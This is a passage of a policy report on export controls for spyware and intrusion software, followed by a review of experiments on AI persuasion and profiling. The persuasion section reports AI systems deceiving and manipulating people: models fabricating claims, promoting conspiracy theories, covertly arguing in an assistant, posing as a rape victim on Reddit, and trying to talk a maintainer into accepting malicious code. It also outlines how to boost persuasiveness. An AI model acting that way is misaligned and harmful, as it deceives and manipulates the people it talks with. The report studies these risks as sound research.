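The amendments kept the word "generation", which caused much of the trouble in 2013. The automatic exploit generators that Bratus and colleagues defended still fall under the software entry, but American researchers can now send them abroad more easily under a new licence exception.

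### License Exception ACE

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), in an interim rule of 21 October 2021, *Information Security Controls* (2021). This was not quite the proposed rule that Pritzker had promised, but BIS took comments before it came into force on 7 March 2022. BIS published the final version in the Federal Register (2022) on 26 May.

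An exporter first checks whether the item is controlled. Published software and information are outside the regulations, and the technology entries don't apply to information exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The exporter needs to consider License Exception ACE only for the remaining items, which BIS calls "cybersecurity items". These include both tools for intrusion software and systems that monitor internet traffic across whole networks.

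The exporter then checks the destination and the buyer together. BIS sorts countries into groups. Groups E:1 and E:2 contain the embargoed countries, such as Iran and Cuba. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, such as China. Groups D:2 to D:4 concern nuclear, chemical, biological and missile proliferation, and Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo.

| Buyer | E:1 or E:2 | D:1 or D:5 | Only D:2, D:3 or D:4 | Other countries |
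|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, or anyone acting for it | Licence | Licence | Licence | ACE |
| Bank, insurer, civil hospital or US subsidiary | Licence | ACE, except for internet-monitoring systems | ACE | ACE |
| Other private buyer | Licence | Licence, unless for vulnerability disclosure or incident response | ACE | ACE |

The top row has small exceptions. Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan are all in some part of Group D, but an exporter can still use ACE to send items to their national incident response teams. It can also give their police and courts digital traces of an attack on, say, a bank.

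"Government" here includes consultants working for a ministry. Since the final rule, it also explicitly includes telecommunications companies in which a government holds at least 25 per cent of the voting shares. Anderson and the groups had asked for something like this in 2015, because governments often run their surveillance through phone companies.

Foreign employees in the United States face fewer restrictions than buyers abroad. The restriction on private buyers in D:1 and D:5 countries doesn't apply to deemed exports, so Google can generally show a controlled tool to a Chinese engineer in California without a licence. Google would need one if the engineer were acting for the Chinese government.

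The last test concerns purpose and overrides the table. An exporter can't use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against information or computers without permission from the owner, operator or administrator. A penetration tester has the client's permission, but a police force that puts spyware on a suspect's phone doesn't have the suspect's, even with a warrant. Read literally, the test therefore requires a licence for spyware sales to any government, friendly or not. That matters because the country groups are a poor guide to repression. The joint filing objected in 2015 that they had not traditionally been based on human rights.

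Bratus and colleagues wanted to write the owner's permission into the definition of the software. BIS instead made that permission a condition of the sale, which lets an official examine the customer and the contract as well as the code.

One of BIS's examples shows how the steps fit together. The head of incident response at an American company plans to train the security staff of a partner company in a D:1 country, and the course involves handing over listed software and information.

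- **Item:** the software is a cybersecurity item, so the exporter needs either ACE or a licence.
- **Destination:** the country is in D:1 and not under embargo, so ACE may be available.
- **Buyer:** the partner is a private company and its staff respond to incidents, so ACE covers them. But the partner has also invited a few government officials, who may bring technical consultants. The officials and their consultants all count as government, so letting them have the software requires a licence.
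- **Purpose:** the course is purely defensive. This doesn't help, because the purpose test can only take the exception away.

If the officials stay at home, the company can give the same course with the same software and no licence.

### A repair by exemption

Wassenaar members exempted certain activities and BIS then exempted most recipients, leaving the definition of intrusion software unchanged. This was probably the only repair available. Attackers and defenders use the same techniques, so any definition narrow enough to exclude defenders' tools risked excluding FinFisher as well, and 41 governments would have had to agree on it. Exemptions avoided a dispute over a new definition. They also suited computer security unusually well because the field already had recognised roles that a rule could refer to, such as software vendors and incident response teams, whereas research on persuasion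 has no obvious equivalent.

The drawback is that people now have to know a good deal about whom they are dealing with. BIS received only 12 comments on the interim rule, which suggests that most of the opposition had faded, but several were about this requirement. One company warned that exporters would have to check for government ties before talking to a foreign researcher or bug hunter, which would discourage collaboration. BIS agreed that they would sometimes have to check, but it kept the requirement because people working for governments in Group D could otherwise get the tools.

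Other commenters thought the two exempt activities were too narrow. Researchers often share knowledge of exploits when there is no particular flaw to fix and no attack under way, and some of that sharing prevents later attacks. BIS replied that much of it, such as describing how attackers operate or naming products that contain flaws, had never needed a licence. General research intended for publication may also be exempt. Neither point covers private exchanges of detailed exploit techniques between specialists. ACE covers many of these, but not an exchange with a private researcher in China who isn't responsible for fixing anything.

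Several people found the rule hard to follow, and BIS rearranged the restrictions after complaints about double negatives. It also made the definition of a government buyer more specific. One commenter criticized BIS's estimate that the rule would cost all exporters together $2,520 a year. BIS had assumed 170 extra applications at just under half an hour each, with labour at $30 an hour, and it pointed out that none of its critics had offered a better figure. But the estimate counts only the time spent filling in the form. It leaves out the time lawyers and engineers spend working out whether they need to fill it in, which was a large part of what researchers feared in 2015.

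## Did the controls limit the spread and misuse of spyware?

The controls probably stopped some sales, and American blacklisting seems to have hurt a few spyware companies. But governments have kept using spyware against journalists, activists and political opponents, and nobody has the data to estimate how much more misuse there would have been without the controls. The most useful official figures come from the EU, which applied the 2013 entries years before the United States did.

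### The EU's licensing figures

Bromley and Maletta compiled these numbers from the European Commission's reports. The right-hand column covers refusals for every kind of listed surveillance tool.

| Year | Licences for intrusion software items | Refusals for all surveillance tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 | No figure |
| 2016 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | 16 | 34 |
| 2018 | 13 | No figure |
| 2019 | 8 | 81 |
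| 2020 | 10 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 35 |
| 2022 | 20 (applications) | 37 |

Intrusion software is a small part of the licensed trade. In 2017, member states granted 168 licences for equipment that intercepts or jams mobile phones, about ten times as many as for intrusion software.

A breakdown of the refusals is available only for that year, when 13 of the 34 were for intrusion software. European officials approved 16 applications for intrusion software, so they refused about 45 per cent. The US refused less than 1 per cent of applications for all kinds of goods in fiscal year 2013, so European officials evidently did not approve these exports automatically. But the numbers are so small that several bad applications from one company could account for much of the European rate.

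The table leaves out sales that companies gave up before applying for a licence, so it can't show how many sales the controls deterred. The figures also start in 2015, so there is nothing earlier to compare them with. The number of licences fell from 25 in 2016 to 8 in 2019, perhaps because companies had learned not to apply for doubtful sales or because they had moved the business abroad, but the figures don't show which.

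The totals also don't show what the companies sold. Bromley and Maletta found signs that some governments use the entry to license advanced penetration-testing tools and exploits. The 20 applications in 2022 could therefore have been for police spyware or for testing kits for banks.

The data are also incomplete. Only 14 of the 27 EU member states reported their surveillance exports for 2022. At least 15 companies in member states make digital forensics tools, which extract data from seized phones and computers, but the EU recorded only two licences or applications for such tools across 2021 and 2022. Many of these companies' products may not meet the control list's technical thresholds and so may not need a licence.

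Most other governments publish even less. Britain and Switzerland release enough detail for outsiders to identify licences for spyware, but the United States doesn't. An August 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress each year on licence applications and enforcement, but the public will see only aggregate statistics.

### Where the companies are

Bromley and Maletta mapped the companies that were making spyware and other covert surveillance tools in August 2025 to see how much of the industry export controls could reach. They found 188 companies in 31 states. About two-thirds were in seven states: China, Germany, Israel, Italy, Russia, Britain and the United States. Only 43 of the companies made spyware, and more than half of those were in India, Israel and Italy.

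Seven of the 31 states are outside Wassenaar: China, Cyprus, Israel, North Macedonia, Serbia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Together they have 41 of the companies, or 22 per cent, but about 40 per cent of the spyware makers, mostly because Israel has 11.

All of these states except China apply Wassenaar's dual-use list voluntarily, so about 95 per cent of the companies are in states that use the list, and the remaining ten are in China. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because there is more public information about companies in Europe and North America than about those in China and Russia.

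A country can use the list without applying it strictly. Korzak points out that Israel's controls on intrusion software are weaker than the ones Wassenaar members agreed on in 2013. Russia, which has 11 of the companies, is a full member of Wassenaar.

Companies can also avoid the controls by moving. After the controls came in, FinFisher's makers reportedly shifted their spyware work to offices in states outside Wassenaar. Korzak thinks companies can easily do this, which other observers call "jurisdictional arbitrage". But some companies stayed and complied. One European maker of network surveillance systems saw advantages in being subject to controls, including more political and economic support from its government. Italy still had nine spyware makers in 2025, more than any other country except Israel, so licensing hasn't driven the industry out of the EU.

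### Sales that got through

In 2022 the Greek government admitted that it had licensed the export of Predator, a phone spyware sold by a group of companies called Intellexa, to Madagascar. Bromley and Maletta cite this as one of the cases over which campaigners and parliamentarians have criticised EU governments. Greece belongs to both Wassenaar and the EU. The controls covered the export, and Greek officials approved it.

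A dispute over NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus phone spyware, shows how little outsiders can check about export licences. In 2019 NSO's owner, the investment firm Novalpina Capital, claimed that NSO had received licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus. Both governments denied it.

Most spyware sales within the EU do not need a licence. The EU keeps a separate list of especially sensitive items that need a licence even to move between member states. The list includes some powerful encryption tools but not intrusion software. A Greek company, for example, faces less scrutiny if it wants to supply spyware to the police in Hungary than to the police in Madagascar.

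A European Parliament committee reported in 2023 that some EU governments had used spyware "for purely political purposes", such as targeting their critics. Parliament called for stronger safeguards, free technical help for victims and a fund for their legal costs. Rijtano (2026) found in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* that none of these measures was in place three years later.

Rijtano also describes the case of Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek journalist who was spied on with Predator. It took almost five years to get a ruling. In February 2026 a court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian, of illegal access to computer systems, misuse of personal data and breaching the secrecy of telecommunications. They face up to eight years in prison. These are ordinary domestic crimes, and prosecutors could have brought the same charges even if Wassenaar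 had never listed intrusion software.

Polish prosecutors have charged nine people in an investigation into the use of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reported that Tusk believes NSO could access the surveillance data, which the company has long denied. If Tusk is right, NSO could have noticed misuse, and it would be much harder for the company to blame only its customers.

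### A control based on human rights

The EU rewrote its dual-use regulation in 2021, after campaigners and members of the European Parliament complained that Wassenaar's entries left gaps and that member states applied them inconsistently. Article 5 of the new version is a catch-all control for unlisted surveillance tools. It applies to items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through the data on their devices or in communications networks.

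Article 5 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation requires a licence to export a cyber-surveillance item that is not on the control list if the item may be intended for use in connection with internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. Unlike an entry on the control list, Article 5 has no technical threshold.

The licensing authority can trigger the control by telling an exporter that it needs a licence, or the exporter can trigger it by reporting a risk it discovers through its own checks. Suppose a Danish company makes a device that copies the contents of locked phones but falls just short of Wassenaar's threshold, and a foreign interior ministry orders fifty. Normally the company could ship them without a licence. But if it learns that the ministry's police search the phones of arrested protesters to find the organisers, it has to tell the authority and may need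 a licence.

As of September 2025, Bromley and Maletta knew of no case in which either had happened. Article 5 also lets individual states require licences for unlisted surveillance tools, but by October 2024 only five had made this automatic. The member states had never used their power under Article 5 to adopt new controls together.

Some notifications may have gone unreported, and the Commission did not publish its guidance for exporters, which lists warning signs, until October 2024. But the second route is weak because it relies on companies to volunteer evidence against their own sales. The word "covert" also excludes facial recognition and software for analysing social media, which count as overt surveillance. Most governments have been unwilling to control these tools for fear of disrupting trade in legitimate security products.

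Listed spyware falls under different human rights criteria. When the buyer is an army or a police force, EU officials must take into account the criteria they use for arms exports. Since April 2025 these criteria have required officials to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the item to "facilitate" repression, and not only to "commit" it. The change matters because spyware helps the police decide whom to arrest but doesn't itself injure or imprison anyone. In many countries a company can challenge a refusal in court, where the government may have to show that the export carried a real risk of abuse. This is harder to show for spyware than for rifles. The official guide to these criteria still deals mainly with military equipment.

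Switzerland adopted a stricter rule in 2015. Its officials must refuse a licence for tools that monitor the internet or mobile phones if there is reason to believe the recipient will use them for repression.

### Blacklisting the makers

The United States instead acted against the companies themselves. Anyone who wants to send items covered by American export rules to a foreign company or person on BIS's Entity List needs a licence. In November 2021 BIS added two Israeli spyware makers, NSO Group and Candiru, to the list, along with one Russian and one Singaporean company. Applications to supply NSO or Candiru face a presumption of denial, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). In July 2023 BIS added four companies behind Predator, the Intellexa companies in Greece and Ireland and the Cytrox companies in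 North Macedonia and Hungary.

A listing restricts what a company can buy from the United States but not what it can sell. NSO can still supply Pegasus to any government Israel allows it to deal with, but it can't count on getting American computers and software.

The Treasury's sanctions go further, banning business with the people and companies they name. In March 2024 it sanctioned Dilian, the corporate offshoring specialist Sara Hamou and five companies linked to Intellexa. Six months later it added the Aliada Group, a British Virgin Islands company, and five people it described as senior Intellexa officials. According to ICIJ's *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions*, the government accused Aliada of enabling transactions worth tens of millions of dollars. The United States has also restricted its own agencies' purchases of commercial spyware and denied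 visas to people involved in its misuse.

Bromley and Maletta write that the American measures are "widely credited" with having a significant impact on the companies, and cite a 2022 Bloomberg report on the drastic steps NSO was taking to survive. NSO has also tried to get off the list, which suggests that the listing harms it. In May 2025 the US government reportedly decided to keep NSO on the list, and nobody had reported its removal by early December 2026.

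But it is hard to tell how much of NSO's trouble came from the Entity List, because the company had other problems at the same time. Journalists had exposed the use of Pegasus around the world a few months before the listing, and WhatsApp was suing NSO for hacking its users. Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reported that a judge had barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users and reduced the $167 million in punitive damages that a jury had awarded.

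The listing did not end the misuse of Pegasus. In *Targeting Democracy* (2026), Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that someone had used it that year to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. Investigators found that at least 14 people in Serbia had been targets of advanced spyware in 2026. Those cases coincided with the run-up to local elections in March.

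Blacklists also depend on naming the right companies. A US official described Intellexa as an "opaque web of corporate entities", according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but suspended it two months later. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

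Other companies can also help a listed company reach its targets. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* found that Candiru's spyware had infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera through targeted advertisements, without anyone clicking on them. It also identified a company, Discover-Tech, that helps spyware vendors track and hack devices.

The sanctions have also weakened. On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted them from Hamou and two others, Andrea Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz, but not from Dilian. Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2025) called this a partial reversal of the first US sanctions over the alleged misuse of such software. The Treasury told the Reuters journalist Satter that it had followed its normal process for reviewing petitions, and that all three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. If so, the sanctions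 arguably worked, because they gave people a reason to leave the business.

Blacklisting can reach even companies that don't export a product. Hackers for hire, for example, break into accounts for clients and may never send controlled software across a border. In September 2026, US lawmakers asked the commerce secretary to blacklist Appin, an Indian company that Reuters had described as a leading cyberespionage firm, according to posts under Techdirt's *entity list* heading.

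### How good was the result?

Bromley and Maletta conclude that export controls and sanctions have "yielded significant results" against the spread and misuse of spyware. Governments have agreed on which tools are the most dangerous, and licence applications give them a record of who is selling what to whom. Officials can refuse a sale or attach conditions to it, and prosecutors can charge a company that sells without permission. Bromley and Maletta also acknowledge that licensing may make the trade seem normal, when many campaigners and human rights experts want to ban it.

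Korzak is more sceptical and draws three lessons:

- Officials used to weigh trade against security. They now also have to consider human rights and the needs of people who defend computer networks, which makes decisions harder.
- The Wassenaar entries were so contentious, especially in the United States, that they held up international progress for years. Governments should therefore pursue several measures at once.
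- Wassenaar's controls have built-in limits. They cover a small part of the technology, they don't bind non-members, and each member applies them in its own way.

Bromley and Maletta's claim about oversight is well supported. The 13 refusals in 2017 show that officials examined particular sales of intrusion software items and blocked them. Their broader claim about spread and misuse is harder to support. The best evidence for it concerns NSO and Intellexa, but the pressure on those companies came from naming them, which did not depend on the 2013 definition of intrusion software.

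Korzak's second lesson is a fair account of American politics, but the American delay may have mattered less to the spyware trade than it seems. The SIPRI map shows only one spyware maker in the United States. The EU, which has many more, applied the controls fairly quickly and with much less controversy, yet Greece still licensed the export of Predator to Madagascar.

On the third lesson, limited membership seems a less serious problem than differences in how governments apply the list. Six of the seven non-member states on the map apply it anyway, but governments disagree even over whether a company needs a licence when it runs the spyware on its own servers and the customer only logs in. Korzak wants a systematic comparison of national licensing decisions, which would require far more data than most governments publish.

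### Working around Wassenaar

Wassenaar members have added other surveillance tools to the control list since 2013. In 2019 they listed certain software that police use to analyse communications data, as well as forensic tools that get past a device's security to copy its contents. Agreement has become harder since Russia, which can veto any addition, began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

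In September 2025, for the first time, the European Commission added items to the EU's export control list that Wassenaar and the other multilateral groups had not adopted. Bromley and Maletta see this as a precedent the EU could follow for new kinds of surveillance tools.

In 2024 Britain and France, whose proposals had led to the 2013 entries, started the Pall Mall Process, a separate effort by governments, companies, academics and campaigners to agree on standards for commercial hacking tools. It produced a voluntary code for governments in April 2025. Under the code, a government should license an export only for "a specific end-user and for a defined lawful and legitimate purpose", and should consider the risk of repression. These terms partly supply the human rights test that Wassenaar lacks for dual-use items.

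By September 2025, 26 states had endorsed the code, including the United States and Greece. Of the three countries with the most spyware makers, Italy had endorsed it, but Israel and India had not.

Guidelines for the industry followed in November 2026. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reported that the United States had backed these as well. The guidelines are voluntary and recommend that companies comply with export controls, assess risks and monitor who can use their products. Access Now, a digital rights group, had pushed for mandatory kill switches, which would let a company disable a tool after selling it. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre said there was little evidence that spyware companies met even their minimum responsibilities under international human rights law.

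Delegates must next decide how to put the code and the guidelines into practice. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that countries are taking their own steps but there is no clear and coherent way to track them.

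## What can AI persuasion and sentiment-targeting tools do?

AI persuasion tools are harder to recognise than spyware because most of their parts are ordinary software. Researchers have shown in large experiments that a chatbot can change people's opinions in about ten minutes, but there is much less evidence that anyone has used one to change many opinions outside an experiment.

### The parts of a system

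Suppose a political party wants to win over voters who are afraid of crime. A complete system would collect data on voters, infer which ones are afraid, and send them messages or hold conversations with them by text message, social media account or chatbot. It would then record who replied or changed their mind, and use the results to improve the next round.

AI has made personal data much cheaper to collect. For *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from publicly searchable sources. It matched professional investigators at answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and locations, at one-eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them highly accurate, and their median guess was that each represented 30 hours of human work. The agent worked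 out one man's home address from his email domain, which contained an abbreviation of his street and house number.

Language models can also infer people's characteristics from the data on their phones. According to Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026), Sarah Radway and colleagues had 465 people run a program on their phones that passed photos, calendars, contacts and locations to a language model. The researchers instructed the model to speculate about the phone's owner. It often identified sensitive characteristics correctly, including health conditions and political beliefs, but was sometimes wrong.

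A general-purpose chatbot is enough to write the messages. In most of the persuasion experiments, the tool was a commercial model with added instructions.

### How far one conversation moves people

The UK government's AI Security Institute reviews two years of its own research in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), covering dozens of studies and over 80,000 participants. It reports that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

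*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest of the experiments. The researchers asked 76,977 UK adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Participants then chatted by text with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

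Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

The design also let the researchers estimate how much each feature of a model added.

| Change to the model | Added persuasion (points) | Accuracy of its claims |
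|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Higher, if the rest of the training was the same |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 | 13 points lower |
| Picking each reply by its predicted persuasiveness (open-weight models) | 2.3 | 2 points lower |
| Imitating earlier successful conversations (open-weight models) | 0.3, possibly chance | 5 points higher |
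| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 10 to 16 points lower in the most persuasive models |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | No figure |

The researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, and a model this small can run on a laptop. The same technique added only 0.6 points to the finished products of the big AI companies.

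So a group with modest resources could build a strong persuasion tool. The hardest part to obtain is probably the record of which conversations persuaded people, because the researchers had to pay tens of thousands of participants to produce it.

### Facts, true and false

Models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best settings produced an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30 per cent of the claims made under those combined settings were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

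The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Lying may matter more when the facts all support one side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling them to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting the theories, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards depend on whoever runs the model, so they offer little protection against someone who has downloaded one and removed its restrictions.

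### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled people across 18,978 conversations. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The best performers could win up to £1,000. AI out-persuaded the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9.

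The AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers then coached the debaters on the AI that had beaten them, and limited an AI to human speed and message length. The coached debaters tied with this slower AI, which made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The advantage might therefore shrink in a phone call, where nobody can deliver 300 words at once.

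Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In another trial, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser by 7 pence. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that we may not learn much about real donations from fractions of a pound. About four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect the effect in a new donation decision.

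### Getting people to act

The effect of AI persuasion on people's opinions is a poor guide to its effect on what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, giving their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

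The models and instructions that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was the most effective approach for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. The additional signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised, while the changes in opinion came mostly from people who didn't. A legal test of persuasive power that measured only opinions would therefore miss much of a tool's ability to mobilise supporters.

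Shopping choices may be easier to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people each chose a book. Between 22 and 61 per cent chose a sponsored one, depending on the experimental condition, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

### Does targeting help?

Sentiment-targeting could help a persuader word a message better or choose whom to send it to. Most of the evidence is about wording, where the benefit looks small.

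In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods of personalisation. They gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labelled with people's age, gender, politics and other details. The third method used those details to choose each reply. No method added more than 1 point.

Other results conflict. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites 2024 research that found AI messages written for a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive than generic ones, and 2025 research that found only small effects. The benefit of targeting may depend on the issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an experiment by Tappin and colleagues in which both targeted and untargeted messages moved opinion on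 a universal basic income, but only targeted messages clearly moved opinion on an immigration policy.

None of this research tests emotional targeting very directly. Age, party and stated opinions are fairly stable, whereas a sentiment-targeting tool might look for someone who is frightened and write to them the same night, which the large experiments did not try.

These experiments also provide little evidence about choosing whom to contact, because researchers assign the messages at random. Targeting may be most useful for making that choice. If petition appeals work mainly on people who already sympathise, a program that can find those people lets a campaign send far fewer wasted messages, even if everyone gets the same text.

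### Products and operations

The GoLaxy documents are the best-known account of a product that combines all these parts. Researchers at Vanderbilt University described these internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, in August 2025. The documents set out a system for gathering social media data, profiling individuals and producing propaganda for them through realistic fake accounts. The company had collected information on more than 100 members of the US Congress. It denied running a bot network or profiling people psychologically. The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy collected and planned than of whether it changed anyone's mind.

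Other Chinese firms besides GoLaxy have raised similar concerns. NDTV's *Made In China AI Is Getting More Persuasive* (2024) summarizes a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, funded by the US State Department. The institute called China's commercial sector "already a global leader" in products that change attitudes or behaviour by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and named several firms that it said were supporting Beijing's propaganda and military goals.

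Since 2024, OpenAI has published some evidence about the reach of influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

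That report covers much weaker models than today's, and a company can report only the operations it catches. More recent cases are more varied. The AI Security Institute lists extremist groups that use AI to expand recruitment, and state-linked workers who use it to build false identities and get jobs at Western companies. In one of the institute's tests, a model tried to talk the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. These examples show that people, and sometimes models, attempt such influence, but they don't show how often it succeeds.

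Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, according to Tadepalli. A few also used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. One campaign reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied, or about two or three of every thousand targeted, kept chatting for an hour or more.

Tadepalli also argues that if the AI advertising worked, the Republicans, who bought about 90 per cent of it, should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence than the reply rate, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and the advertising might have prevented a bigger defeat.

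An experiment on Reddit suggests otherwise. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue with them. Linch reports that the accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users for how often they changed minds. The AI lied freely, in one case posing as a rape victim. Real propagandists would lie too, which makes the experiment more realistic than most. But the posters had asked for arguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

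### Will the laboratory results carry over?

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts the experimental results but expects them to matter less than many people fear. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

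Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people. A saving of a quarter to a half would matter to a campaign, but it is far smaller than the drop in the cost of writing the messages.

The best test of Simon's argument came two months later. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that spent eight weeks arguing against their opinion on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the unmodified assistant, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

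The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that the covert argument changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and that the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

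This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The researchers had picked an issue that fits naturally into talk about jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, only a third of the treated group had encountered the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to the app, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end.

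But lack of exposure can't fully explain the small effect. Even if the entire effect came from that 60 per cent, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations per person. The chatbot could mention the policy only in passing, because a longer argument would have made the attempt to persuade obvious. Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers.

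This is strong evidence about a general assistant with a hidden agenda. It is weaker evidence about a fake friend on a messaging app or a swarm of accounts that makes a fringe opinion look popular, since their operators don't have to keep customers happy.

Those possibilities are closer to what worries Linch, who writes for the research group Forethought. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI could soon become substantially better at persuasion than the most gifted human politicians and diplomats. Linch counts building relationships and movements as persuasion, along with changing what people think everyone else believes. Linch also thinks experiments understate what the models can do, because academic studies lag behind new models and ethical rules stop researchers from trying the nastier methods.

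Linch and Simon mostly agree about how persuasive AI is now. Linch puts its real-world persuasive ability somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's, largely because it has had so little visible effect. They disagree about what better models will change. Linch also now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate AI research.

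The experiments give some reason to doubt that better models will suddenly become much more persuasive in short text conversations. Ten times more computing power added only 1.6 points, and AI already writes faster than anyone can read. The experiments are much less informative about long relationships. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes studies at the AI Security Institute in which people sought more and more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A companion that someone talks to every evening already has their attention, and it could argue openly without seeming out of place. A months-long trial of such companions with unpaid users would do more to settle the dispute than another contest with debaters.

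## Has any government already controlled the export of persuasion technology?

China comes closest. Since August 2020, companies have needed the Chinese government's permission to export personalised recommendation technology, such as the algorithms that decide what a TikTok user sees next. A former Cambridge Analytica employee told the British Parliament that Britain had once controlled exports of a method of analysing audiences, but the evidence for this is weak. The nearest European and American rules cover surveillance tools, personal data or particular companies.

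### One line in a Chinese catalogue

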